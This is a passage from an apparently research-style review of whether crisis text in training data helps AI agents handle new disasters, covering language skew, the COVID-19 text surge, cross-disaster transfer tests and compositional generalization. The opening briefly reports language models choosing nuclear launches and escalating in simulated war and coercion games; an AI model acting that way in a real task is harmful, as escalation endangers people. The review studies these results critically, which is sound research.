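Training data could plausibly have caused this, but the experiment does not establish it. The Japanese word for Hiroshima appeared only once in 8,646 explanations. Claude Sonnet also used moral language most often in French, at 93 percent, and never launched in French when it was winning, although France has its own nuclear weapons and has never been attacked with them. The developers' later safety training could also have affected some languages more than others.

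### Chinese and Western models

Researchers can also look for an effect of training data by comparing models from different countries. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) had eight models play the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in five-round games about American pressure to acquire Greenland. On average, the three Chinese models (DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6) behaved modestly differently from the four American models and the French model Mistral Large 3.

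In the English games, Kimi K2.6 escalated most often, in 31.7 percent of its moves, and Claude Opus 4.7 least often, in 8.4 percent. But escalation did not neatly follow the developers' countries, since DeepSeek escalated less overall than both Grok 4.2 and Mistral. Adl and Williams also used each model's choices in the English games to estimate the weight it placed on not breaking norms. The estimate was negative for Kimi and GLM, while DeepSeek's was positive and higher than those of Mistral and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

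Comparing models by country of origin would not isolate the effect of training data even if the models were divided perfectly, because Chinese and American developers also choose different model sizes, post-training examples and safety rules. With only three models in one group, a single unusual model can shift the average. The reported statistical significance is extremely high, but the calculation treats more than 77,000 moves as separate observations, although players in a game respond to one another. In Touchent's experiment, the Chinese models Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 launched in nearly every condition, but so did GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 3.

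The Greenland study cannot show whether language affected the outcomes of its games. Adl and Williams planned games in Danish and Chinese as well as English. When they checked the response times, lengths and costs in their records, they could not confirm that a real model had played any of the 1,043 Danish and Chinese games. A program that returned mock answers had apparently produced most of them. The United States acquired Greenland peacefully in 49 of the usable Danish and Chinese games, compared with 9 of 2,037 in English, which would suggest a large effect of language if a real model had played them all. In English, 317 of the 2,572 games also appeared to be mock ones, which makes the comparison between countries less certain too.

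### Can knowledge cross between languages?

Some of the skew may not matter, because a model can learn something in one language and use it in another. A model trained on an Italian account of a landslide may be able to answer a question about that landslide in English. Speakers of a language with little text could then benefit from what the model learned in other languages.

*Same violence, different answer* (2026) gives some support to this idea, though it concerns coercive control of women rather than disasters. Hebrew has about nine million speakers and Arabic more than 400 million, yet models gave some of their most protective answers in Hebrew and some of their least protective in Arabic. The paper suggests that models process Hebrew more like English, so Hebrew answers benefit from safety work done in English. Models may handle Arabic more separately, in which case it would need its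 own safety work. This explanation is a conjecture, but the result shows that having more speakers does not guarantee a language more protective answers.

The Arabic answers identified the controlling behavior as often as the Hebrew ones, but they were weaker at the next steps, such as countering a woman's self-blame or refusing to write a letter that would help someone control her. A model may therefore recognize an emergency equally well in two languages but give worse advice in one of them.

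Models can also favor information in one language over conflicting information in another. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) placed contradictory facts in different languages within a long text and asked models about them. Several clearly tended to answer with the fact written in the language of the question. If the health office wrote to the hospital's agent in the national language and the neighboring doctors wrote in a minority one, the agent might choose masks over gowns because of the language of its instructions. *Cross-Lingual Stability and Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Models for Humanitarian NLP* (2025) raises a similar concern that language bias in systems that classify reports of human rights violations could lead to uneven assessments across regions.

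Transfer between languages can only help with information that reached the training set in some language. It could make up for the German newspapers' neglect of a landslide if English or Indonesian newspapers covered it and the developer kept those pages, but not if people discussed it only on local radio.

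## The surge of text about COVID-19 as a natural experiment

Almost no text about COVID-19 existed at the end of 2019, but by the following summer there was an enormous amount. Comparing models trained on data from before and after this surge should therefore give some idea of what a model gains when a catastrophe becomes one of the best-documented events in its training data.

Governments and hospitals in many countries also faced the same virus within a few months, and they made an unusual variety of decisions. The text about the pandemic therefore varies much more in the responses it describes than in the kind of threat.

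### The size of the surge

Krawczyk, Chelkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Online News Media Coverage of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, collected the headlines and summaries of 26 million articles from the front pages of 172 news sites in 11 countries. Between January and mid-October 2020, 25.3 percent of articles contained a word such as "covid", "lockdown" or "pandemic". The same words appeared in 0.03 percent of articles from 2015 to 2019, mostly in stories about lockdowns over guns. By comparison, Donald Trump, who was running for re-election, appeared in an average of 2.5 percent of articles in 2020.

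The share of news articles about COVID-19 varies with the country and the method. *Infoveillance of the Croatian Online Media During the COVID-19 Pandemic* classed about 57 percent of articles in eight Croatian outlets as related to the disease, using its own list of coronavirus terms.

Scientists also responded quickly. The PubMed database added 58 to 78 coronavirus articles a month in late 2019 and 8,985 in May 2020, according to *Tracking and Mining the COVID-19 Research Literature*. *How COVID-19 affected academic publishing* (Whitaker, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025) counted 508,436 papers with COVID-19 in the title from 2020 to 2022, or 3.7 percent of all research published in English. The annual count peaked at about 193,000 in 2021 and was still about 165,000 in 2022.

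The Allen Institute for AI, which later developed Olmo 3, gathered much of this research in a public dataset called CORD-19. *Exploring the evolution of research topics during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Invernici, Bernasconi and Ceri, 2023) reports that the final version contained 1,056,660 records, about 370,000 of them with full text. Many records were duplicates or incomplete, and cleaning left 357,170 distinct English abstracts. About 28 percent of these concerned epidemiology, 20 percent psychology and 19 percent the biology of the virus. All of these papers add to topical coverage, but those on subjects such as the structure of a viral protein add nothing to decision coverage.

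COVID-19 soon drew more tweets than earlier epidemics had. *EPIC30M* (Liu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) reports 4.7 million tweets about six outbreaks since 2009, including 2.8 million about H1N1 influenza and only 12,063 about the Ebola outbreak that began in 2018 in Kivu, Democratic Republic of the Congo. By mid-2020, another team had collected 152 million tweets about COVID-19, or 30 million without retweets. The searches used different keywords, so the comparison is approximate.

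The surge on Twitter was also brief. Guo, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis (2021), in *How COVID-19 Is Changing Our Language*, collected tweets with the hashtags "covid19" or "coronavirus" and found 35 million in April 2020 but only 13.4 million in June.

### How much of it is still in the corpora

No one seems to have published a count of COVID-19 text in a current pretraining corpus, but the share of news in web text allows a rough estimate. News articles made up 9.0 percent of the unfiltered web text that Wettig and colleagues sorted. If a tenth of those articles dated from 2020 (a guess) and a quarter of the 2020 articles concerned COVID-19, pandemic news from that year would make up about 0.2 percent of the corpus. In a web collection the size of Olmo 3's, that would be around 10 billion tokens. The DCLM-fasttext filter, which cuts the share of news to 3.9 percent, would reduce the estimate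 to about 0.1 percent.

The full-text papers in CORD-19 would add about 2 billion tokens, assuming 6,000 tokens per paper. Blogs, government pages and later news would add more. Given the earlier middle estimate of 2 percent, COVID-19 could easily account for a tenth or more of the crisis text in a corpus.

Much of this text may have disappeared from the live web, but Common Crawl keeps its old crawls, so a developer who uses the whole archive can still train on pages copied in 2020.

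In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) sorted three large corpora by year and measured how far each year's pages differed from those of 2013 in subject, grammar and meaning. The differences grew almost steadily. Thomas and colleagues do not single out 2020 or 2021, although a surge of this size might have been expected to make those years stand out. The sharpest yearly change in subject matter came in 2017, when Common Crawl began to collect pages from many more websites. They also point to a rise in AI-written text after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

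The corpora may contain a lot of text about COVID-19 even if comparisons between years show little change. A page crawled in 2021 may date from 2012, which makes the years look more alike. Broad subject labels also hide any change within a subject, such as health writers turning from influenza to COVID-19. Even if 2 percent of a year's pages were about the pandemic, they would barely shift an average over all of that year's pages.

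Thomas and colleagues then trained a separate model with 411 million parameters on each year's pages. They calculated the extra prediction error from training on the wrong year as

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t),

where L(s, t) is the error on pages from year *t* of a model trained on year *s*. The extra error grew smoothly with the number of years between *s* and *t*, and it was larger when a model had to predict later text than when it had to predict earlier text. Models therefore become less suited to new text even without a pandemic, which makes it harder to say how much of any decline after 2019 was due to COVID-19.

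### Models from before the pandemic

Current models have learned the language of 2020, which older models struggled with. The older models' difficulties still show how a new event affects a model whose training data ended before it.

Researchers often measure this with perplexity, which is

exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ)),

where p(xᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the *i*th of *n* words. A perplexity of 22 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among 22 equally likely words.

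In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained models on text up to September 2017 and tested them on text from 2018 and 2019. Perplexity was up to 16 percent higher than for models trained on the same amount of text including those two years, and the difference grew with time. Using larger models did not solve the problem. The test text ended before the pandemic, though Lazaridou and colleagues named "COVID-19" as perhaps the most notable recent example of a new word.

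In the news articles, average perplexity was about 22 for all words but 110 for words that were new or had suddenly become common. When such a word first appeared in an article, its perplexity was about 695. The second time, it fell to 76 if the first appearance was still within the stretch of text the model could use. The hospital's agent should therefore have little trouble with the name of an unknown disease once a report has mentioned it, though working out what to buy is much harder.

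In *Time Machine GPT*, Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues (2024) trained twelve small models, one for each year from 2011 to 2022, using only news and Wikipedia text from before the end of that year. The words "COVID-19" and "coronavirus" had very high perplexity for the pre-pandemic models and very low perplexity for the later ones. The team also tried to turn the 2022 model into an older one by training it further on text from earlier years, but both words remained much too predictable, so this method does not remove hindsight leakage.

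Drinkall and colleagues' original models avoid this leakage, but they are far too weak to manage a hospital's supplies, even in a simulation. Each has only 117 million parameters, and they did little better than guessing on two tests of common sense.

The associations of familiar words also changed. Guo and colleagues compared how words were related to one another in their COVID-19 tweets and in general tweets from before 2017. "Hero" moved away from "veteran" and "superman" and towards "frontliner", while "quarantine" moved away from "flu" and towards "corona". Some of the difference arises because the older tweets covered all subjects, not just epidemics.

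Commercial systems that predict demand from past sales faced a different problem in 2020, because customers' behavior had changed. A program that had learned a city café's usual weekday sales would have ordered far too much milk once office workers stayed at home, and more text about viruses would not have helped it. Daníelsson and Uthemann warn of the same problem in finance.

### What abundance bought

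Most tests of what models gained from COVID-19 text had them sort tweets or articles into categories, and used models much smaller and older than today's chatbots. In these tests, training on additional text about the disease helped only a little. In *Testing the Generalization of Neural Language Models for COVID-19 Misinformation Detection*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2021) compared 15 models on five datasets and found no significant advantage for those specially adapted to COVID-19.

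*Emotion analysis and detection during COVID-19* (Sosea, Pham and colleagues, 2021) found that training on text about the pandemic made a model slightly better at recognizing emotions in tweets about it. The study covered eight emotions and measured performance by F1 score, which balances false alarms against missed cases. A general model scored 0.635, and a model that had also trained on 97 million tweets about COVID-19 scored 0.644. Both had learned to label emotions from the same set of ordinary Reddit comments.

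The same models did worse when they learned from another disaster than when they learned from everyday conversation. After learning to label emotions from tweets about hurricanes, they scored between 0.41 and 0.44, below the 0.50 scored by a simple list of emotional words. The COVID-19 tweets were also closer in vocabulary to the Reddit comments than to the hurricane tweets. These results somewhat support the view that everyday material can prepare a model for a crisis, though the two training sets also differed in size and in how people had labeled them.

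Even when there is a lot of text about a pandemic, it may be about places other than those where a model is used. In *Enhancing Crisis-Related Tweet Classification with Entity-Masked Language Modeling and Multi-Task Learning*, Seeberger and Riedhammer (2022) trained models to sort tweets into 25 kinds of information, such as news or requests for search and rescue. The training set covered 51 events and the test set another 21. The models did worse on COVID-19 than on any other type of event, although three of the training events were also about COVID-19. Seeberger and Riedhammer conclude that regional differences within one global event can strongly affect how well a model does.

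One possible reason is that models learn the names in the training tweets instead of the situations they describe. When the team hid many of the names and places during an extra stage of training, the score on new events rose from 0.27 to 0.31, while the score on other tweets from the training events fell from 0.53 to 0.48. Those figures cover all types of event, so they do not show that names caused the poor results on COVID-19. The tweets most useful to rescuers were also rare in the data, with 0.4 percent about search and rescue and 0.9 percent about moving people, compared with 25 percent about news.

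A crisis also changes as it goes on. Sosea and colleagues labeled the emotions in 2,847 tweets spread evenly from January 2020 to June 2021. A model trained on tweets from the first six months scored 0.600 on tweets from the last six, while one trained on the same number of tweets from the last six months scored 0.633. The largest difference was for anticipation, where the scores were 0.485 and 0.631. People in early 2021 were looking forward to vaccinations, which hardly anyone had been discussing a year before. The model trained on older tweets did slightly better on disgust.

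The vocabulary changed gradually but greatly. On a scale where 1 means identical word frequencies, the similarity between the first and second months was 0.97, and it fell as low as 0.63 by the eighteenth. The main subjects moved from the outbreak in China to lockdowns and government payments, then to schools, vaccines and the wave of cases in India. Even a large collection from the first spring could therefore omit many later decisions, such as whom to vaccinate first.

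### Another disease

Text about COVID-19 could help a model with outbreaks of other diseases because many problems recur, including shortages, overcrowded wards and public distrust. It could also lead a model to expect other diseases to behave like COVID-19. Mpox, which reached many new countries in 2022, spreads mainly through close, prolonged contact, and vaccines developed for smallpox already protected against it. A model that assumed mpox was like COVID-19 would overestimate how fast mpox would spread and might plan for a long wait for a vaccine.

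There is little evidence on how well training on COVID-19 text transfers to other diseases. *COVID-19 South African Vaccine Hesitancy Models Show Boost in Performance Upon Fine-Tuning* (Perikli, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2023) reports the most direct test. It tested two models trained to recognize attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines in South African tweets on 20,604 tweets about mpox that people had labeled positive, neutral or negative.

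| Method | Correct labels on mpox tweets |
|---|---|
| Calling every tweet negative | 42.5% |
| Two general sentiment models | 39% and 40% |
| Two COVID-19 models | 47% |
| VADER, a program based on word lists and rules | 50% |
| The COVID-19 models after training on mpox tweets | 68% and 69% |

The COVID-19 models beat the general ones but did worse than VADER and only slightly better than calling every tweet negative. Some of their errors came from a change in what the labels meant. In the first task, the labels reflected attitudes to vaccination, but in the second, "negative" meant overwhelming fear and distrust of the government's response.

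Perikli and colleagues take the improvement after further training as evidence that the two sets of tweets have much in common. But they did not train a model on the mpox tweets alone, so the whole improvement could have come from the labeled mpox tweets rather than the earlier COVID-19 training.

The study also cannot show whether a model would choose the right supplies in a new outbreak. Researchers could test this by asking a model to make the hospital's choice between masks and gowns for an invented disease or H5N1 influenza, while varying the stated probability of airborne spread. If a shortage of either would do equal harm, the model should switch from gowns to masks at 50 percent. A model anchored to COVID-19 might switch at 20 percent, because nearly all its training text about recent pandemics involves masks.

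### Too many things changed at once

The pandemic is a natural experiment only in a loose sense, because much besides the amount of COVID-19 text changed after 2019. Models grew larger, and developers changed their filters, added reinforcement learning and trained models to follow instructions. From late 2022, web crawls also contained more AI-written text. If a current model gives better advice about an outbreak than a 2019 model does, any of these changes could be the reason.

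The yearly models of Thomas and colleagues avoid some of this because they share a design and a training budget, but their training pages also differ in everything else that changed on the web from year to year. A cleaner experiment would train two identical models on the same recent corpus, but in one copy it would replace the COVID-19 pages with other writing about health and remove less obvious traces of the pandemic, such as hospital plans revised because of it. Both models would then manage the same outbreak of an invented disease. If the model without the COVID-19 pages did just as well, the surge would have added little beyond facts about COVID-19.

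## Whether learning from past crises carries over to the next

For at least a decade, researchers have trained programs on some disasters and tested them on others. Much of this work is in crisis informatics, where researchers build programs to sort the messages people post in an emergency so that responders can find needs and damage. Most of the programs learn from messages that people have already labeled. In *Rapid Classification of Crisis-Related Data on Social Networks using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Nguyen, Al Mannai and colleagues (2016) point out that no labels exist when a new disaster begins, and that volunteers then provide them in small batches. A program that had learned enough from earlier disasters could start sorting messages in the first hour.

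### Holding out a whole disaster

The usual way to test such a program is to shuffle all the messages or images, train on most of them and test on the rest. A leave-one-event-out test instead trains the program on every crisis in the dataset except one, tests it on that one, and repeats this for each crisis.

Shuffling the photographs makes a program look better than it is because the same disasters appear in both training and testing. Suppose a fire damaged 90 percent of the buildings in one town and a flood damaged 10 percent in another. A program that had learned only to tell the towns apart could label every building in the first town as damaged and every building in the second as undamaged. It would be right 90 percent of the time on shuffled photographs but would have no basis for judging buildings in a third town.

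*Shortcut Learning in Geospatial Foundation Model Embeddings for Cross-Disaster Damage Assessment* (Shibli, Nascetti and Ban, 2026) tested how well programs could detect whether a satellite image contained a damaged building. A score of 0.5 was no better than guessing. When the test images came from disasters left out of training, rather than from a random shuffle of all the images, the average score fell from 0.807 to 0.638 on a dataset of 19 disasters and from 0.818 to 0.568 on the 11-disaster dataset from *BRIGHT* (2025).

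Shibli and colleagues also tested programs that were given no images. One, given only the type of disaster and details of the camera and image source, scored 0.725 on shuffled images from the first dataset and 0.498 on unseen disasters. Another, given only the number of buildings in each image, scored 0.653 on unseen disasters in the second dataset, better than the programs given the images. They caution that these results don't show which of the available shortcuts the image programs used.

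Some standard tests have the same weakness. *A simple, strong baseline for building damage detection on the xBD dataset* (2024) notes that the original division of the widely used dataset put images from every test disaster into the training set. The paper's new division assigns each disaster to only one set, and it keeps neighboring disasters together because some had struck the same area. A contest described in *Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level* (2026) used two 2025 disasters that were absent from its training data, a wildfire in California and a hurricane in Jamaica.

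### From one disaster's messages to another's

Results for text vary widely. Padhee, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Clustering of Social Media Messages for Humanitarian Aid Response during Crisis*, trained a program on 966 tweets about Hurricane Dorian to recognize informative ones. It correctly classified 87.7 percent of other Dorian tweets and 82.1 percent of tweets about floods in Sri Lanka. For hurricanes Harvey and Maria, its accuracy was only 54.3 and 59.9 percent, not much better than the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

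In an earlier study, *Cross-Language Domain Adaptation for Classifying Crisis-Related Short Messages*, Imran, Mitra and Srivastava (2016) used the harder task of sorting tweets into several kinds of information. They took earthquakes in the order they happened and trained on earlier ones to sort tweets about the next. The table shows F1 scores.

| New earthquake | Trained on the previous earthquake | Trained on all earlier ones | With labels from the new one added |
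|---|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica, 2012 | 0.57 | Same | 0.84 |
| Guatemala, 2012 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Bohol, Philippines, 2013 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Nepal, 2015 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.86 |

Training on more earthquakes improved results for Guatemala and Bohol but made no difference for Nepal. The results in the last column required about 600 to 2,000 labeled tweets from the new earthquake, which nobody would have in the first hour.

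Labels from a past disaster were useful when the new one was of the same type. Labeled Italian tweets helped with Spanish tweets but not with English ones.

In *Cross-Lingual Query-Based Summarization of Crisis-Related Social Media*, Vitiugin and Castillo (2022) compared how well programs handle a new language and a new event, using tweets about five disasters in four or five languages each. Their program scored 0.925 when trained on the same disaster in other languages, and 0.894 when trained on the other four disasters in all their languages. Three of the four rival programs also did worse on unseen events, but the fourth did much better on them. Vitiugin and Castillo suggest that the programs learned places, impacts and needs specific to each crisis. The difference is small and comes from only five disasters, but it is evidence against treating translation as the main obstacle.

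The most encouraging results come from Sánchez and colleagues, who merged seven datasets into one covering 53 events and kept training and test events separate. A program trained on English tweets about floods and explosions scored 0.89 on earthquakes, while one trained on other earthquakes scored 0.84. The first program had about three times as much training data, which may explain its higher score. On floods, a program trained on other floods scored higher than one trained on other hazards (0.90 against 0.87), even though it had less than a third as much training data.

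Their task was also much easier, because the programs only had to identify whether a tweet concerned a crisis, and many of the unrelated tweets were spam or advertising. Floods and earthquakes may share enough vocabulary for a program to detect that something bad has happened, but not enough for it to identify what people need.

### Why the scores fall

As with the COVID-19 tweets, one likely reason is that programs learn names instead of situations. If most tweets with a certain hashtag reported damage, a program can learn to predict damage from that hashtag, which doesn't help when the next disaster has a different one. Dates and coordinates can mislead in the same way. *STAGE* (2026) describes a system that looks for tweets reporting the causes of events in other tweets. Its score fell by 0.038 when it was trained on a wildfire and tested on Hurricane Harvey, but by 0.328 in the opposite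 direction. The paper suggests that the system's use of dates and coordinates was partly to blame, though the hurricane's training labels were also less reliable.

Disasters also produce different mixes of messages. *LLM-guided Semi-Supervised Approaches for Social Media Crisis Data Classification* (Ativo, Tran and colleagues, 2026) used ten disasters from HumAID, a public collection of about 77,000 tweets sorted into ten categories. Reports of dead or injured people made up 26 percent of the training tweets about California's 2018 wildfires and 0.8 percent of those about Hurricane Dorian. Of the training tweets about the floods in Kerala, India, 54 percent concerned rescue, volunteering or donations.

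This alone can ruin a score. Suppose a program catches 90 percent of the tweets about casualties and wrongly flags 5 percent of all others. If *s* is the share of tweets about casualties, the proportion of its alerts that are correct is

0.9*s* / (0.9*s* + 0.05(1 − *s*)).

That comes to 87 percent for the California wildfires and 13 percent for Dorian. The program classifies each tweet as accurately as before, but most of its alerts are now false.

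Inconsistent labels can make a program look worse than it is. Padhee and colleagues counted a tweet as informative only if it concerned help that was requested or on its way. A tweet about a collapsed bridge would not meet that definition, but someone else could easily label it informative. They cite an advertisement for a knitted top called Irma, which people had labeled informative in a dataset on other hurricanes. Their program classified it as uninformative, which was correct by their definition.

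Differing definitions probably don't explain everything, since the Sri Lankan, Harvey and Maria tweets all came from the same public dataset and the program did well on the first. The definitions may have conflicted more often over the American tweets, or the program may have failed to learn something it needed. Researchers could test this by relabeling a few hundred Harvey tweets according to the Dorian instructions and scoring the program again, since any remaining errors would be failures to transfer.

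### Remedies

Seeberger and Riedhammer had already improved results on new events by hiding names during training. In *Generalizing to Unseen Disaster Events* (2025), Seeberger, Freisinger and colleagues split three collections of tweets by date, training a program on earlier disasters and testing it on later ones. Randomly hiding names, hashtags and numbers raised the F1 score by 0.5 to 2.5 points out of 100.

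Their full method added a second, smaller model that predicted the category from the names, hashtags and numbers alone. During training, the system combined the two models' answers, so learning those cues helped the main model less. The researchers discarded the smaller model before testing. They also gave the main model a separate way of weighing words for each type of disaster. Together these steps raised the scores by a modest 2.1 to 4.4 points.

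Krishnan, Purohit and Rangwala (2020), in *Diversity-Based Generalization for Unsupervised Text Classification under Domain Shift*, penalized a model when its parts gave weight to the same words, so that it would not depend on a single cue. They trained it on messages about Hurricane Harvey and tested it on messages about Hurricanes Florence and Irma. Across these tests and a standard set of product reviews, their method matched others that had trained on unlabeled text from the new subject. This is useful in the first hour of a crisis, when even unlabeled messages are few.

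Nguyen and colleagues found that when they had labeled tweets from a new disaster, adding all their data from earlier ones either lowered accuracy or barely changed it. They got better results by first training a model on the new tweets, keeping only the old tweets it labeled correctly, and then training on the two sets together. So most of the improvement in the last column of the earthquake table probably came from the new labels.

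The experiments of Ativo and colleagues show the value of the first few labels most clearly. They trained a small language model on each of their ten disasters, with and without help from GPT-4o. In the assisted version, GPT-4o guessed the categories of the remaining training tweets, and two copies of the small model learned from those guesses and from each other.

| Labels per category from the disaster itself | Small model alone | With GPT-4o's guesses |
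|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.423 | 0.608 |
| 10 | 0.517 | 0.619 |
| 25 | 0.563 | 0.631 |
| 50 | 0.606 | 0.645 |
| All | 0.678 | Not tested |

They estimate that the whole process would cost about $36 and take under an hour for a new disaster, given access to powerful computers.

### Large language models

In the same experiments, GPT-4o on its own scored 0.641 zero-shot, meaning that it received definitions of the categories but no labeled examples. That is 0.037 below the small model trained on every available label from the same disaster. In the 2016 earthquake experiments, having no labels from the new event lowered scores by 0.14 to 0.71. The tasks and datasets differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap has clearly narrowed for large models.

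*Evaluating Robustness of LLMs on Crisis-Related Microblogs* (Imran, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found much the same when testing six language models on all 19 HumAID disasters. GPT-4o scored 0.762 with no examples, compared with 0.78 for an older model trained on labels from those disasters. These scores are higher than those in the later experiments partly because the 2024 study left out a vague category, "other relevant information", on which GPT-4o later scored only 0.276. Giving GPT-4o ten examples of each category reduced its score slightly, to 0.737.

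The remaining gap may have more to do with the labels than with the models. GPT-5.1, which newer models have since replaced, did no better than GPT-4o when Ativo and colleagues tried it. In the 2024 test, GPT-4o put 24 percent of the tweets labeled as urgent needs under rescue and donations, often because it treated a general appeal for donations as a sign that work was already under way. People could reasonably disagree about such tweets. A model can learn the labelers' habits by training on the labels, but has to guess them if it has only the definitions.

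Small language models have gained less. Seeberger and colleagues gave four of them the labeling guidelines and one example per category. The best, with 14 billion parameters, scored 0.578 on later disasters in HumAID, while their own much smaller model, trained on earlier disasters, scored 0.707. Labels from past disasters therefore still help a hospital or relief team that has to run a model on its own computer.

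The large models' results are open to serious doubt. The HumAID disasters happened between 2016 and 2019, the labeled tweets have been public since 2021, and GPT-4o's training data run to 2023. GPT-4o had almost certainly learned about these disasters from news and encyclopedias, and it may have trained on the tweets and their labels. The 2024 study reports no check for this. Zero-shot here means only that the prompt contained no examples.

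Prior knowledge could help, but it cannot be all that matters, because the small language models also came out years after these disasters and still did poorly. McDaniel, Scheele and Liu (2024), in *Zero-Shot Classification of Crisis Tweets Using Instruction-Finetuned Large Language Models*, found that three commercial models assigned tweets to humanitarian categories better when the prompt named the event. The name may have helped the models draw on what they had learned about the event, or it may simply have made a short tweet easier to understand.

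*Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026) comes close to a fair test. It uses Bangla comments on Bangladesh's July 2024 uprising, which GPT-4o-mini could not have learned about in training. Of the models tested by prompting alone, GPT-4o-mini did best, and seven examples in the prompt helped the stronger models more than the smaller ones. But the task was to judge the comments' sentiment, and models often missed sarcasm. A closer equivalent of the HumAID tests would collect and label tweets from a disaster in the past few months, then compare a current model with a small one trained on those labels.

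### Sorting messages and making decisions

A correct label is often of little use to a responder. Molek, Venable and colleagues (2026) asked in *Edge-Deployable LLMs for Classification and Value-of-Information Ranking of Disaster-Related Tweets* whether posts contained enough information to act on. For requests and urgent needs, they looked for six facts: where help was needed, what had caused the need, any hazards to aid workers, how to reach the place, what people needed and how many needed it.

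Of 1,651 tweets that people had labeled as requests or urgent needs, 410 stated none of these facts, only 18 stated four, and none stated more than four. These counts come from GPT-4o, whose judgments matched those of one of the researchers in 356 of 360 cases on a sample of 60 tweets.

Gemma 3, a small model, selected 97 tweets, including 16 of the 18 most informative. This would save responders a lot of reading, but people had already sorted the tweets it started from. When small models had to find the urgent requests themselves, the best F1 score was only 0.394. Another model caught 82 percent of the urgent requests, but only 9 percent of the tweets it flagged were real requests.

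Sorting tests therefore measure one skill a crisis agent needs. An agent that mistakes an appeal for donations for a delivery under way could leave people without supplies. But in a sorting test, someone has already recorded the right answer, delay does no harm, and a mistake does not change the next message.

In a leave-one-event-out test of decisions, researchers would train an agent on the decision contexts from all but one crisis, then have experienced emergency managers judge its choices in the held-out crisis without knowing how that crisis ended. The managers would also judge an agent that had not trained on any of the crises, because a capable model might choose well without that training. No published study seems to have done this with a language model. Even a large study would yield only one independent result per crisis.

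## Can a model combine familiar parts to meet an unprecedented crisis?

How well a model could cope with a new event depends on what is new about it. For a model trained on ten hurricanes, an eleventh is a new event of a familiar kind. The hospital's outbreak is harder to classify, because each of its problems is ordinary, but they may never have occurred together before.

| What is new | Example at the hospital |
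|---|---|
| The combination | The data feed fails on a day when the supervisor is unreachable |
| The magnitude | Staff need forty times the usual number of masks |
| The causal rule | Patients are most infectious a week after they recover |

Compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts, can fail even if the agent knows every part. When the stock feed fails, the agent normally asks the supervisor to have somebody count the shelves. When the supervisor is away, it normally checks the stock figures to see whether an order can wait. If both happen on the same day, neither remedy works, because the first needs the supervisor and the second needs the feed.

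In symbols, the value of an action *a* is

V(a) = V_feed(a) + V_supervisor(a) + I(a),

where the first two terms measure how well the action deals with each problem alone, and I(a) is the extra effect of having both at once. If I(a) is near zero, the agent can add up what it already knows. If it is large, examples of the separate problems will not reveal it, and the agent has to work it out from knowing why each remedy works.

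When a crisis is larger than earlier ones, the agent may only need to scale up a familiar plan. But if it needs forty times as many masks, the supplier may not have enough, and the agent will need a different plan. A new causal rule is probably the hardest case. If recovered patients spread the disease, for example, the masks should go to the outpatient clinic, but everything the agent learned from earlier outbreaks would lead it to send them to the wards.

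### Tests on language models

Researchers have tested similar distinctions on language models, mostly with mathematics and puzzles. *OMEGA* (2025) divides its problems into harder versions of a familiar type, problems that combine skills a model learned separately, and problems where familiar methods work badly and a new strategy works better. Fine-tuning Qwen models produced notable gains on the harder versions, limited gains on the combinations, and little or no gain on the problems that favored a new strategy.

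The last category comes closest to testing new causal rules, but not very close, because the rules of mathematics stayed the same and the model only had to find another way of using them. The models are also well over a year old, so the scores are weak evidence of what current ones can do, and the order of difficulty is more informative.

Other studies examine whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to combine skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) defines a skill as a reusable step in solving a problem and draws a graph of which steps depend on which. For the hospital, choosing what to buy would depend on estimating the stock, which would depend on noticing that the feed had stopped.

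*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used the game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3, 5 and 7, for example, a player can reach 40 by calculating (3 + 5) × (7 − 2), or 28 by calculating 3 + (5 × (7 − 2)). Both solutions use three operations, but the first has two equal halves that can be calculated separately, while the second is a chain in which each step after the first needs the previous result.

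After reinforcement learning, models solved games with more numbers than they had practiced on and games whose solutions had shapes absent from training. They learned the evenly divided shapes first. They remained unreliable on chains that nest to the right, as in the second example, even when these were no deeper than others they could solve, possibly because a model writing such a solution from left to right has to commit to "3 +" before working out the rest. If so, the number of familiar parts in a crisis may matter less than how they depend on one another.

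*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) also reports gains on tests where a model must follow a command such as "jump twice and turn left" after learning its parts in other commands. Rewarding only the final output worked better than training the model to copy correct answers token by token, especially for complex combinations. This is encouraging for crisis training, because a designer can often judge a result without knowing the ideal steps to reach it.

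So reinforcement learning does seem to teach new combinations, at least within one kind of task. Every Countdown game uses the same four operations, whereas *OMEGA* tests combinations of skills from different kinds of problem, which may explain its weaker results. Every task in these studies also has an answer that a program can check. Countdown players are told which numbers to use, but the hospital's agent has to work out for itself which skills it needs.

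### A weather model that never saw a strong cyclone

The clearest experiment on extremes missing from training data comes from meteorology. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used FourCastNet, a model that predicts the state of the world's atmosphere six hours ahead and repeats the step to forecast several days. The team trained it on data from 1979 to 2015 in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather based on observations and a physical model.

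They made four reduced versions of this training set. Stronger storms have lower pressure at their centers, so for the first version they removed every snapshot in which air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed roughly every snapshot with a tropical cyclone of Category 3, 4 or 5, which amounted to a quarter of the data. For comparison, they made a second version by removing the same number of snapshots at random while keeping all the strong cyclones. The other two versions each left out strong cyclones from only one ocean basin. They trained five models on the full set and five on each reduced set, 25 in all, and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

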